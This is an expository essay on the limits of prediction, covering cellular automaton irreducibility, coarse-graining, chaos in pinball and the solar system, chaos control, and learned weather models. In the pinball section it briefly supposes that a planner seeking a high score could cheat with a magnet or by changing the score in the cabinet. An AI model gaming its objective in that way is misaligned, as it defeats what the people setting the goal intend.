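In Rule 110, small patterns travel across a regular background and change when they collide. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that the rule is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Matthew Cook proved this in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). His proof, explained in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), uses a simple machine called a cyclic tag system, which deletes the first bit of a string and, if the bit was a 1, adds the next block from a repeating list to the end. Cook showed that some cyclic tag system can imitate any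 computer, and that Rule 110 can imitate that system. The starting row contains the program and its data, with one repeating pattern on the left, another on the right, and a finite pattern in between.

A universal system can be slow at simulating other computers, and Cook's version was exponentially slower than the computer it simulated. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) reduced the slowdown to polynomial and so proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete.

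P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the input size. NC is the class of problems in P that parallelise very well, meaning that a polynomial number of processors can solve them in a time that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input size. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every problem in P can be translated into it, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a fast parallel method for everything in P. Most computer scientists believe that P and NC are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, no fast parallel method exists for Rule 110.

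With one processor for each cell, direct simulation takes t parallel steps. The theorem means that, if P differs from NC, no method can cut a million parallel steps to around 20, the number of binary digits in a million, for every starting row. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) proves a similar result for simple agents walking on a grid and takes P-completeness to mean that direct simulation is optimal. That claim is too strong, because the theorem doesn't rule out a method that takes only √t parallel steps, which would be a thousand instead of a million.

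No method can compute row t of Rule 110 for every starting row with total work that grows only with the number of digits in t. This limit doesn't depend on any conjecture. Rule 110 can run any program with only a polynomial slowdown, so such a method would speed up every program exponentially, and computer scientists proved in the 1960s that some programs can't be sped up that much.

These results all concern methods that must work for every starting row. Some rows are still easy to predict. For example, an entirely white row stays white forever under Rule 110. There is no proof that Rule 30 is universal or P-complete. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists the universality of Rule 30 as an open problem. The notes at Wolfram Science put rules like Rule 90 in NC, but say only that Wolfram strongly suspects Rules 30 and 110 are outside it.

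### Questions that no computation can settle

Some questions about a system's long-run behavior are undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case in a finite time. The standard example is whether a computer program will ever stop. Any universal system has questions of this kind, such as whether a certain pattern will ever appear.

Cristopher Moore extended this to simple mechanics in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990). He showed that a single particle moving through a suitable three-dimensional force field can simulate any computer, so almost any question about its long-run behaviour is undecidable. His construction stores the computer's memory in the digits of the particle's position, with no limit on how many digits matter. Even slight disturbances from a real particle's surroundings would erase that memory, so the result applies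 only to ideal mechanics.

A rule called Life Without Death illustrates the difference between slow and undecidable. Cells on a two-dimensional grid turn on if exactly three neighbours are on, and never turn off. Griffeath and Moore proved in *Life Without Death is P-complete* that predicting the rule for a finite time is P-complete, while its long-run behaviour on a repeating background is undecidable. A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead faces only the first problem, since it can always get the answer by running those steps. Undecidability matters when the planner needs a guarantee with no time limit, for example that a machine will never enter a dangerous state.

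### Perfect knowledge of the start doesn't help

All these limits hold even if the planner knows the initial conditions perfectly. Rule 30 starts from a row with one black cell, so unlike in a chaotic system, there is no measurement error to grow. Laplace's intelligence would still have to do the calculation, even though it would know both the rule and the starting row.

But a computer can predict an irreducible process without skipping any steps if it runs them faster than the world does. Suppose someone built a mechanical version of Rule 30 that updated once a second. A chip that updated the same row a billion times a second could predict the machine's next 30 years in about one second. Irreducibility therefore limits prediction most when the world's steps are faster or more numerous than the computer's. Atoms are the obvious example, because a simulation has to follow them in femtosecond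 steps.

### Predicting a coarser version

A planner may not need to predict every cell. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for coarse-grained versions of all 256 elementary rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and, at greater length, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

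Their procedure starts by dividing the row into blocks of N cells. They run the original rule for N steps on every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks, which gives the middle block's new contents. Then they choose a way of labelling blocks that drops some detail, for example "black" if every cell in the block is black and "white" otherwise. Finally, they check whether the labels of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's next label. If they do, the labels form a new automaton that can run by itself, with one of its steps replacing N of the original's. If two arrangements with the same labels lead to different results, the attempt fails and they try another labelling or block size. With P for the labelling, f for the original rule and g for the new one, the requirement is

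P(f applied N·t times to the starting row) = g applied t times to P(starting row)

for every starting row and every t. They allowed no approximation.

Rule 146, for example, looks random but has a simple coarse version. It makes a cell black when the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111. Checking the cases shows that three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, which must come from seven the step before, and those from nine. So a block three cells wide is completely black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were completely black at the start. Completely black blocks therefore follow Rule 128, under which large black regions shrink steadily from their edges. A forecaster can predict exactly when each large black region will vanish without working out the random-looking pattern around it.

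Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules equivalent to them when left is swapped with right or black with white. They don't know whether these rules lack a coarse version or whether finding one takes more computing power than they had. The number of possible labellings grows so quickly with block size that they could check every two-label scheme only for blocks of up to four cells. They suspect the search was too small, because their numerical experiments suggest that almost every rule has a coarse version at a large enough scale.

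Even Rule 110, which is irreducible by their definition, has a predictable coarse version, but that version is trivial. The pattern 01010 can occur in Rule 110's starting row but never afterwards, so a labelling that marks only blocks with this pattern produces a coarse automaton that goes blank after one step and stays blank. Their other coarse versions of Rule 110 keep most of its detail and its full complexity. One of them uses blocks of six cells and merges just two of the 64 possible block patterns.

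They found a better example in a 14-colour universal automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Filling the gaps in its rule table in a particular way lets a four-colour version correctly track three kinds of lasting structure while leaving out everything more complicated. This proves that a system can be irreducible in detail and still have large-scale features that are easy to predict.

Those features may not be worth predicting. The figure of 240 counts any labelling that loses some information and still gives a consistent rule, even if it discards almost everything or saves almost no work. From a random starting row, even the coarse version of Rule 146 soon predicts only that there will be no large black regions, which is right but not very informative. For a block to be black after 30 steps, 63 neighbouring cells must all have been black at the start, and the chance of that is about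 one in 10¹⁹.

More importantly, Israeli and Goldenfeld could choose whichever labelling worked, whereas a planner's goal determines what it needs to predict. If a bomb will go off when the millionth cell of Rule 30's centre column is black, knowing that about half the cells are black doesn't help someone decide whether to leave the room.

### Carrying the results over to nature and people

Physical systems can do irreducible computations, since computers are physical systems, but it isn't known how often other systems do. Moore proved that predicting a standard model of a magnet at absolute zero is P-complete in three or more dimensions. In this model, each atom takes the direction that most of its neighbours have. But his proof arranges the atoms into logic gates, and ordinary iron doesn't start out that way. Wolfram conceded that the known ways of building computers out of physical systems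 were "arcane". He still argued that irreducibility is common, because scientists know few shortcuts and so study many systems only by simulation. This is reasonable evidence, but scientists would also rely on simulation if shortcuts existed and nobody had found them.

The essay *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025) makes a similar point about very capable AI, that "no shortcut known" usually means only that nobody has found one yet, not that none exists. A superintelligence would find shortcuts that people have missed, but it couldn't create one where none exists, and often it couldn't tell in advance whether there was one to find.

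The coarse-graining result also carries over imperfectly. Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement for every starting row, which is much stricter than what a planner needs. Many useful coarse descriptions in physics, such as the kettle's temperature, are only approximate, so the failure to find an exact one for Rule 30 is little evidence that messier systems lack useful ones. But an automaton has a known rule that a computer can test exhaustively on small blocks. Nobody can do that for an economy, so even a good coarse description of one would not be guaranteed to hold from every starting state.

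Road traffic shows how coarse prediction might succeed in human affairs. Rule 184 is a simple model of a one-lane road in which each black cell is a car that moves forward if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser version with three labels, roughly for empty road, moving traffic and jams. Without tracking individual cars, it predicts where the jams will be, which is what a driver choosing a route wants to know. But the model doesn't account for drivers changing route when they hear about a jam.

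*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) is more optimistic. It suggests that a predictive theory of a complex system may only require finding the right level of description, and it cites Rule 110 as a case that becomes much simpler when coarse-grained. But the simpler version goes blank after a single step, so the example is weak support for hopes of forecasting an economy.

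Some processes in human affairs have no known shortcut because people use computers to make decisions. A trading firm may buy or sell according to the output of a long program, and a rival that wants to predict the trade may have to get a copy of the program and run it. Most decisions aren't like this. A planner can predict that a commuter will go to work on Monday without simulating her brain, but it might need something close to that simulation to predict the exact words of a conversation she has there.

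## Pinball and the growth of small errors

Rule 30 is hard to predict only because of the computation, since a planner can know its starting row exactly. A pinball's path is a simple geometry problem, but nobody can know exactly where the ball starts, and that tiny uncertainty ruins the forecast within about a dozen bounces. This is an example of what physicists call chaos, in which small differences in initial conditions grow exponentially even though the system follows fixed laws.

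### Three discs and a ball

Heninger wrote *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023) for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, to show that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. He reduced the pinball machine to three round discs at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball never loses speed. The player tries to launch the ball so that it bounces among the discs as many times as possible.

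Imagine two balls launched in the same direction on parallel paths, a tiny distance db apart. Let b be the distance by which a ball's path would miss the disc's centre, and let θ be the angle between the path and the line from the centre to the point of impact. Then b = R sin θ, so the two balls strike at angles that differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it came in, which doubles the difference, so the outgoing paths diverge by 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disc, the distance between them is at least

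2L dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5ᴺ. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows after 12 bounces to

10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² ≈ 0.024 metres

That is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disc. If one ball hits the next disc in the centre, the other misses it.

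The factor of 5 is a rough figure. Heninger ignores that the two balls are already moving apart when they reach the second disc. Including this raises the factor to about 6.9 for a ball that bounces straight back and forth between two discs, and the forecast then fails after ten bounces. He also treats the ball as a point, but a real pinball is 27 mm wide, which leaves less room for the paths to spread between bounces. With both corrections, the factor is about 3 and the forecast lasts about 18 bounces. The rest of the argument works for any factor above 1.

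### Why better measurement buys so little

In any chaotic system, a small error δ grows on average to δe^(λt) after a time t. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of about 2.7. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast is good for a time

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

For the pinball, with time counted in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6, and the Lyapunov time is about 0.6 of a bounce. With Δ set to the disc's radius of 2 cm, the formula gives:

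| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the forecast fails |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm (a sheet of paper) | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm (a small bacterium) | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ m (a millionth of an atom) | 20.5 |

Measuring the ball's starting position a million times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(10⁶)/ln 5, or between eight and nine bounces, whatever the original precision. The forecast loses about 0.7 of a decimal digit of precision in the ball's position with each bounce, and a million-fold improvement adds only six digits. Doubling the forecast from 12 bounces to 24 would require a starting error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, thousands of times smaller than a proton. Heninger and Johnson describe this pattern as logarithmic returns.

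Better measurement extends a forecast much further when motion isn't chaotic. If a ball rolls across an empty table and its speed is uncertain by 1 mm per second, the forecast of its position is off by 1 cm after ten seconds. Halving the error in the speed doubles that time to twenty seconds. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023) makes the same distinction and calls a response regular if errors grow more slowly than exponentially.

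The formula for T assumes that the forecaster's laws are exactly right. Suppose instead that a planner knows the starting position perfectly, but its model misplaces the ball by a small distance ε at every bounce. Each new error then grows along with the old ones, and after N bounces the total is

ε(1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5ᴺ⁻¹) ≈ ε5ᴺ/4

Compounding error is the growth of error along a rollout as the model is fed its own mistakes. If the model adds an error ε the width of an atom at each bounce, the planner loses the ball after about 13 bounces, even with a perfect starting measurement. That is only about one bounce later than with an atom-sized error in the measurement. The model's first mistake accounts for four-fifths of the total error.

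In principle, better measurement can extend a pinball forecast without limit, though with diminishing returns. Weather forecasts may have a limit however good the measurements are, because their errors may grow faster the smaller they are.

### Planets and black holes

At a metre per second, the pinball's 12 bounces take a little over half a second. The planets' motion is also chaotic, but *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) gives the solar system a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes about 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, after 100 million years. Astronomers can therefore calculate the planets' precise positions for a few tens of millions of years ahead, but predicting their motion beyond 100 million years is practically impossible.

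A hundred million years is about 20 Lyapunov times, and 12 bounces of the pinball take about 19. The logarithm in the formula is therefore nearly the same for both, so almost all of the difference between half a second and 100 million years comes from the Lyapunov time. Knowing that a system is chaotic is of little use to a planner unless it also knows how the Lyapunov time compares with the length of its plan.

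To estimate odds beyond 100 million years, Laskar simulated the solar system 1,000 times from slightly different starting positions, for 5 billion years each. He used equations that average out the planets' yearly motion and follow only the slow change in the shape of their orbits. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became very elongated, with an eccentricity above 0.6 (a circle has eccentricity 0). When he used Newton's laws without general relativity, Mercury's eccentricity rose to 0.9 in more than half the runs. Relativity makes Mercury's orbit turn faster by only 0.43 arcseconds a year, but that is enough to keep it further from a resonance with Jupiter. As in Frigg and colleagues' fish pond, running the model from many starting points didn't give the right odds when the laws were slightly wrong.

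Three bodies of similar mass can be far less predictable than the planets. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 trios of equal masses that start at rest and fall towards each other. Such a trio tumbles around until two bodies pair off and the third escapes. Since Newton's laws are reversible, the team checked each run by playing it backwards to see whether the bodies returned to their starting places. At close to the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half the trios failed this test. The team then reduced the error tolerance ε in stages to 10⁻⁷⁰, and the fraction that failed fell roughly as

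f ≈ 1.4 × ε^0.029

Calculating ten billion times more accurately therefore only halves the number of failures.

They applied this to three black holes of a million solar masses each, about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. Up to 5% of such trios would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which many physicists think is the smallest meaningful distance. Boekholt and colleagues call these trios fundamentally unpredictable. The figure applies only to trios with no overall rotation, which are a special case. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) finds regular regions of starting points among the chaotic ones at every scale, including below the Planck length. If a trio starts inside a regular region, a microscopic disturbance doesn't change how it ends.

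### Is an atom's width the limit?

Heninger chose a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres because he thought it was the best that physics allows. He says that nobody can, even in principle, set the ball's position more precisely than the diameter of an atom, and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty relation:

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here Δx is the uncertainty in position, Δp is the uncertainty in momentum (mass times velocity), and ħ is a constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. But the relation limits only the product of the two uncertainties, so it doesn't single out the size of an atom. For a ball of mass m, the uncertainty in velocity is at least ħ/(2mΔx), so a heavier ball can have a more definite position and velocity at the same time.

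A pinball weighs about 80 grams. Fixing its position more tightly makes its velocity less certain, and that adds to the position error as the ball moves. For a ball followed over a time t, the best compromise leaves a total uncertainty of

δ = √(ħt/m)

For an 80-gram pinball and a time of one second, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, or a fortieth of the width of a proton. With this value, the horizon formula gives 21 bounces instead of 12. Atomic size is the right scale for an electron in an atom, but a pinball is about 10²⁹ times heavier than an electron.

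A real machine wouldn't get near this limit. At room temperature, heat alone gives an 80-gram ball a random drift of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second, so it strays by a couple of atoms' widths in one second. Twelve bounces is therefore a sensible figure for a machine in an ordinary room, but the reason is heat rather than quantum mechanics. An experimenter could in principle reduce the drift by cooling the machine or measuring the ball more carefully. The forecaster would also need a map of the bumps on the discs, which are many atoms high even on polished steel.

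The forecast would soon also depend on things outside the machine. The gravity of a 70 kg person standing a metre away shifts the ball by about 6 × 10⁻¹² metres between bounces. If the model leaves the person out, this error grows enough to ruin the forecast by about the fourteenth bounce. To predict 20 bounces, a planner would have to simulate the people in the room.

Correcting the quantum limit makes the smallest possible starting error about 2.5 million times smaller, but adds only nine bounces to the number Heninger thought could be predicted. He also concluded that a full quantum calculation would do no better, because the wave that describes the ball spreads at the same rate as the ordinary error, until the ball could be found almost anywhere on the board.

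### Do some skills have low ceilings?

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that even unlimited thinking would add little foresight on some tasks. They note that a superintelligence could have little room to outdo people either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no intelligence can do it well. They call the second case a low ceiling and argue that long-range prediction of chaotic systems has one, since thinking cannot replace digits that nobody measured. In the pinball example, Heninger expects a superintelligence with better cameras and more precise machining to beat people at predicting where the ball will be after eight bounces, but to fail beyond 12.

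This claim holds for predicting a particular path without interfering. It doesn't extend to the statistics, which Heninger and Johnson concede a superintelligence might forecast better than people do. Boekholt and colleagues, for example, mapped how long each trio lasted before it broke up, once at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and once at 10⁻⁷⁰. Individual trios often had very different lifetimes in the two maps, but the maps did not differ significantly in a statistical test. If a planner needs only the odds, as a casino does, the less precise calculation may be good enough.

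The dispute is about whether limits on prediction also limit skill. Heninger writes that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics have objected that this would rule out human planning too, since people grow crops and schedule flights without being able to predict the weather a month ahead. Chaos would hold a superintelligence close to the human level only if people had already found nearly all the regularities that can be used for planning, and nobody has shown that they have. This objection defeats the broad claim that more intelligence soon stops helping, but not the narrower claim that chaos limits particular forecasts.

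Pinball players are a counterexample, as Heninger partly admits. He says professionals catch the ball on a flipper, wait, and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They do well by keeping the ball out of the chaotic parts of the board. He calls the result "a pretty boring game", and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back. But a planner trying to get a high score has no reason to avoid a boring game. It could also cheat by using a magnet, or by opening the cabinet and changing the score.

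The 12-bounce limit applies to a player who acts only once, at launch. For a player who can keep touching the ball, the limit depends on how well they can correct errors.

### Steering what nobody can forecast

*The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) quotes a slogan of the mathematician John von Neumann from around 1950: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." The physicist Freeman Dyson disagreed in lectures in 1985, arguing that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable, because a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another.

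*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how small pushes can control a chaotic system. Such a system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are paths that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. The system never stays on one by itself, just as a ball never stays balanced on a saddle. But it keeps passing close to these orbits, and small pushes can then hold it on one.

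Dubé and Després illustrate this with a standard equation for a population x, on a scale from 0 to 1:

x(n+1) = r x(n) (1 − x(n))

When the growth rate r is 3.8, the population jumps around chaotically from step to step. However, if x is exactly 1 − 1/r, or about 0.7368, it stays there. Close to that value, each step multiplies the error by −1.8, so x overshoots further each time. Now suppose a controller can adjust r slightly. Raising r by a small amount δr raises the next value of x by about 0.194 δr, so an error δx cancels if

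0.194 δr = 1.8 δx

or δr ≈ 9.3 δx. If x is 0.0001 too high, the controller raises r from 3.8 to about 3.8009 for one step. The next error is then less than 0.0000001, whereas without the correction it would have been 0.00018. In a computer test, Dubé and Després used such corrections to hold the system in repeating cycles of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 steps, for 2,000 steps each, without ever needing to change r by more than about 0.1%.

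The sensitivity that ruins long forecasts helps a controller, because tiny corrections can have large effects. Ott and colleagues point out that small adjustments to a system with a stable cycle can only shift the cycle a little. With a chaotic system, the controller can choose among many orbits and switch between them.

The three discs have such an orbit too. A ball sent exactly along the line joining the centres of two discs would bounce back and forth forever. Suppose a camera can locate the ball to within 0.1 mm and a motor can shift the discs slightly before each impact. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, but then the camera locates the ball again and the motor cancels most of the error. In principle the ball could stay there for thousands of bounces, even though the camera's error is a million times the width of an atom. A forecast made from a single measurement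 loses 0.7 of a digit of precision at every bounce, but a controller can restore that precision by measuring again.

### What the corrections require

The planner must be able to adjust something that affects the system, and one of the system's existing orbits must suit the planner's purpose. Ott and colleagues' method doesn't require the system's equations. The controller can use a record of measurements to find the orbits and learn how to keep the system near one, although finding them takes time and data.

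The controller must then wait until the system wanders close to the chosen orbit. The smaller the corrections it can make, the longer it has to wait on average. Random disturbances must also be small compared with the corrections. When Ott and colleagues added noise to a simulated two-variable system, it stayed near the target most of the time, but an occasional large disturbance pushed it back into chaos until the controller could regain control. More noise made this happen more often. The controller also has to keep making corrections, because the orbit is still unstable and the chaos returns without them.

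A controller also has to measure the system, work out the correction and apply it before the error grows too large. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, deal with systems too fast for this by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. This gives the controller more time but requires it to forecast further ahead. According to *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos*, the 1990 method doesn't work directly on frictionless systems, which include Heninger's idealised pinball, but an extended version does.

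All these methods keep a system near an orbit by correcting it repeatedly, so they need forecasts only a step or so ahead. Using one tiny push to reach a distant goal is much harder, because the planner has to know where the push will lead. Laskar did this in a simulation of the solar system. He ran it for 500 million years, tried four changes of 15 metres in the position it had reached, ran each version for up to another 500 million years, and kept the one in which Mercury's orbit became most elongated. After 13 rounds of this, Mercury's eccentricity was above 0.9, high enough for it to hit Venus. But nobody could choose those changes for the real solar system, because each choice relied on a forecast far beyond the 100 million years for which the planets are predictable.

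## Weather forecasting by equations and by learned models

Nobody can steer the atmosphere with small pushes, so anyone whose plans depend on the weather has to forecast it. Weather services have done this by computer since the 1950s. They measure the atmosphere around the clock and find out within days how wrong each forecast was, which makes weather forecasting the best-measured attempt to simulate a large part of the world. Forecasters now have two kinds of world model. One uses physical equations to calculate the weather step by step, and the other learns its transition rule from records of past weather.

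### How a physics-based forecast works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each one. Its transition rule comes from the equations for Newton's second law applied to air and for the conservation of mass, water and energy. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for the whole atmosphere, so the model approximates them with arithmetic on neighbouring cells and advances every cell by a short time step.

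ICON, a model that the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology developed, follows sound waves, and its steps have to be short enough that a wave can't cross a whole cell in one step. With cells 20 km wide it uses steps of 36 seconds, in which sound travels about 12 km. With cells 2.5 km wide it uses steps of 4.5 seconds. The finer version has 64 times as many cells and needs eight times as many steps, so it should cost about 512 times as much. When Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran both, the cost rose about 450-fold, from 2,900 core-hours to 1.3 million. (A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour.)

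A thundercloud may be only a few kilometres wide, which is too small for a model with 20 km cells to represent. The model instead estimates the average effect of such clouds from each cell's temperature and humidity. This coarse-graining is less convenient than the kettle's because the particular clouds that form go on to affect the large-scale weather.

The forecast also needs initial conditions, but instruments don't measure most grid cells. Weather services take a recent forecast as a first guess and correct it towards the latest readings from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. Meteorologists call the result an analysis. Since every analysis contains errors, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

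### How meteorologists score a forecast

Predicting that July will be warmer than January takes no skill. Meteorologists therefore subtract the long-run average for the place and date from both the forecast and the actual weather, and compare the remainders, which they call anomalies. Let f be the forecast anomaly at a point on the map, o the observed anomaly, and w the area that the point represents. After removing each map's overall mean, the anomaly correlation coefficient is

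ACC = Σ w f o / √(Σ w f² × Σ w o²)

An anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) of 1 means that the forecast has the highs and lows in the right pattern, and 0 means that its pattern is uncorrelated with the real one. The test usually uses a map of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up. Forecasters conventionally call a forecast skilful while its ACC is above 0.6.

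That threshold is less arbitrary than it looks. If the forecast anomalies vary as much as the real ones, with variance σ², the mean squared error is

MSE = 2σ²(1 − ACC)

Always predicting the long-run average gives an error of σ². A forecast's error reaches that level when its ACC falls to 0.5, so a forecast whose ACC has dropped to 0.6 is close to its prediction horizon.

Squared error also rewards forecasts for staying close to the average. A forecaster who shrinks every predicted anomaly by multiplying it by the ACC reduces the error to σ²(1 − ACC²). At an ACC of 0.6, the error falls from 0.8σ² to 0.64σ², although the forecast contains no new information about the weather and its ACC hasn't changed.

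### Where the two-week limit comes from

In 1966 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit to extrapolations from that figure. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. By the horizon formula for pinball, each halving of the starting error would add five days, so on this reasoning better measurement could still extend the limit.

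Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather forecasts have a limit that better measurements can't extend. He studied a simplified turbulent flow with eddies of many sizes, and found that errors in the smallest eddies spread to larger ones so quickly that even the largest become unpredictable within about two weeks. Lorenz later acknowledged that his equations left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, but more realistic models have given similar figures. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend skilful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to represent individual storms, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

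Two weeks is the approximate limit for a single forecast of middle-latitude weather, and Heninger and Johnson's ten days is closer to what forecasters achieve now. The two-week figure is an estimate from models. Nobody can observe the limit directly because, as Selz and Craig point out, that would require a second Earth identical to this one except for a tiny disturbance.

### The butterfly effect in the strict sense

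In the strict sense, the "butterfly effect" means that smaller errors grow faster, so better measurement cannot extend the forecast horizon past a finite limit. People often use the term for any kind of chaos.

A rough argument shows how this can happen. Suppose that an error in eddies of one size spoils the eddies twice as large in about the time the larger ones take to turn over. Measurements of wind energy below a scale of about 400 km imply that this time is proportional to the eddy's size to the power 2/3, so halving the size multiplies the time by about 0.63. If the last doubling in size takes one day, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies arrives after

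1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days

A forecaster who removes all errors except those in eddies one-eighth of the final size gets the first three terms of the sum, or about two days. Perfect knowledge down to the smallest eddies would add only 0.7 days. In the pinball game, every term would be equal, so the forecaster could keep extending the forecast by measuring more finely. Weather patterns larger than 400 km behave more like pinball because an eddy's turning time at that scale hardly depends on its size.

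In the atmosphere, the fast growth of errors starts in storms. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describe three stages. Within 6 to 12 hours, tiny errors change which clouds form and where. Waves in the air and the outflow from cloud tops then spread the errors outwards. Finally, the errors grow to the scale of whole weather systems and, after about two weeks, to the scale of the planet.

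To measure how quickly small errors grow, researchers ran five forecasts in the ICON weather model from starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. The energy of wind errors is proportional to their square, so a thousandfold cut in the errors is a millionfold cut in their energy. In ordinary chaos, these smaller errors would grow at the rate ICON shows for errors of today's size, and the cut would delay error growth by about eight days. But in the version with 2.5 km cells, the energy of the errors grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, which erased most of the benefit of the better measurement. At the ordinary rate, that growth would have taken nearly a week.

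Today's forecasts don't usually reach this limit. Their starting errors are so large that errors in whole weather systems dominate from the beginning. The growth of storm-scale errors would dominate only if forecasters cut the starting errors to 10 or 20% of their present size. Better instruments and analyses can therefore still lengthen forecasts by several days before further improvements add little.

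### Forecasts learned from past weather

Learned models replace the equations of motion with a neural network trained on weather records. Most use ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by fitting a physics-based model to old observations. The network learns from about 40 years of these records to predict the weather a fixed number of hours ahead. It can then serve as a transition rule, and a ten-day forecast is a rollout without actions.

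Three models illustrate the main designs:

- Pangu-Weather describes the atmosphere by five quantities at 13 heights and four at the surface, on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, which comes to about 70 million numbers. It consists of four separate networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A forecaster uses the longest steps possible and fills in the times between with the shorter ones.
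- GraphCast takes two states six hours apart and predicts the next one, six hours later. It passes information between points on a mesh that covers the globe, and has only about 37 million adjustable parameters.
- GenCast starts from random noise and refines it in stages into a possible state of the weather 12 hours ahead, given the two previous states. Different noise gives a different possible future, so repeated runs produce an ensemble.

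Pangu-Weather and GraphCast each produce a single forecast and are trained to minimise its average error. This favours blurred forecasts. If a storm might hit either of two towns, forecasting moderate rain in both gives a lower average error than forecasting a heavy storm in one. GenCast was designed to avoid this by producing several sharp forecasts, each showing a different possible outcome.

Once somebody has trained a learned model, running it is very cheap. In Selz and Craig's first study, the costs of a three-day experiment were:

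| Model | Grid spacing | Time step | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON, fine | 2.5 km | 4.5 seconds | 1,300,000 |
| ICON, coarse | 20 km | 36 seconds | 2,900 |
| Pangu-Weather | about 28 km | 1 to 24 hours | 16 |

Much of the reduction in computation comes from taking longer time steps. Coarse ICON takes 2,400 steps to cover a day, and Pangu-Weather can do it in one. A learned model can also leave out processes that a solver must track, such as sound waves.

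### How the two kinds compare in 2026

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that learned models now beat the best physics-based ones on many standard scores for forecasts from a few days to two weeks ahead. Leading weather centres are bringing learned models into operation, and ECMWF has built its own, AIFS, with an ensemble version. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that learned models rival physics-based ones at ranges from the next few hours to about a month.

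But a centre that switched off its physics-based model would soon be unable to run its learned one. Beucler and colleagues note that learned models are trained on a physics-based reconstruction of past weather, and that their starting states generally come from combining observations with a physics-based model. Some newer systems forecast directly from observations, but even these rely on observational products that involve physical modelling.

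Learned models can also do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which are unlike anything in their training data and are often what people most need to plan for. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, Pangu-Weather and GenCast predicted broadly realistic tracks for the first few days, but neither represented the storm's intensity well. A small additional model, trained to estimate a typhoon's strength from the coarse forecast around it, recovered much of the missing skill. The coarse forecast therefore contained information about the strongest winds, even though it didn't show them directly.

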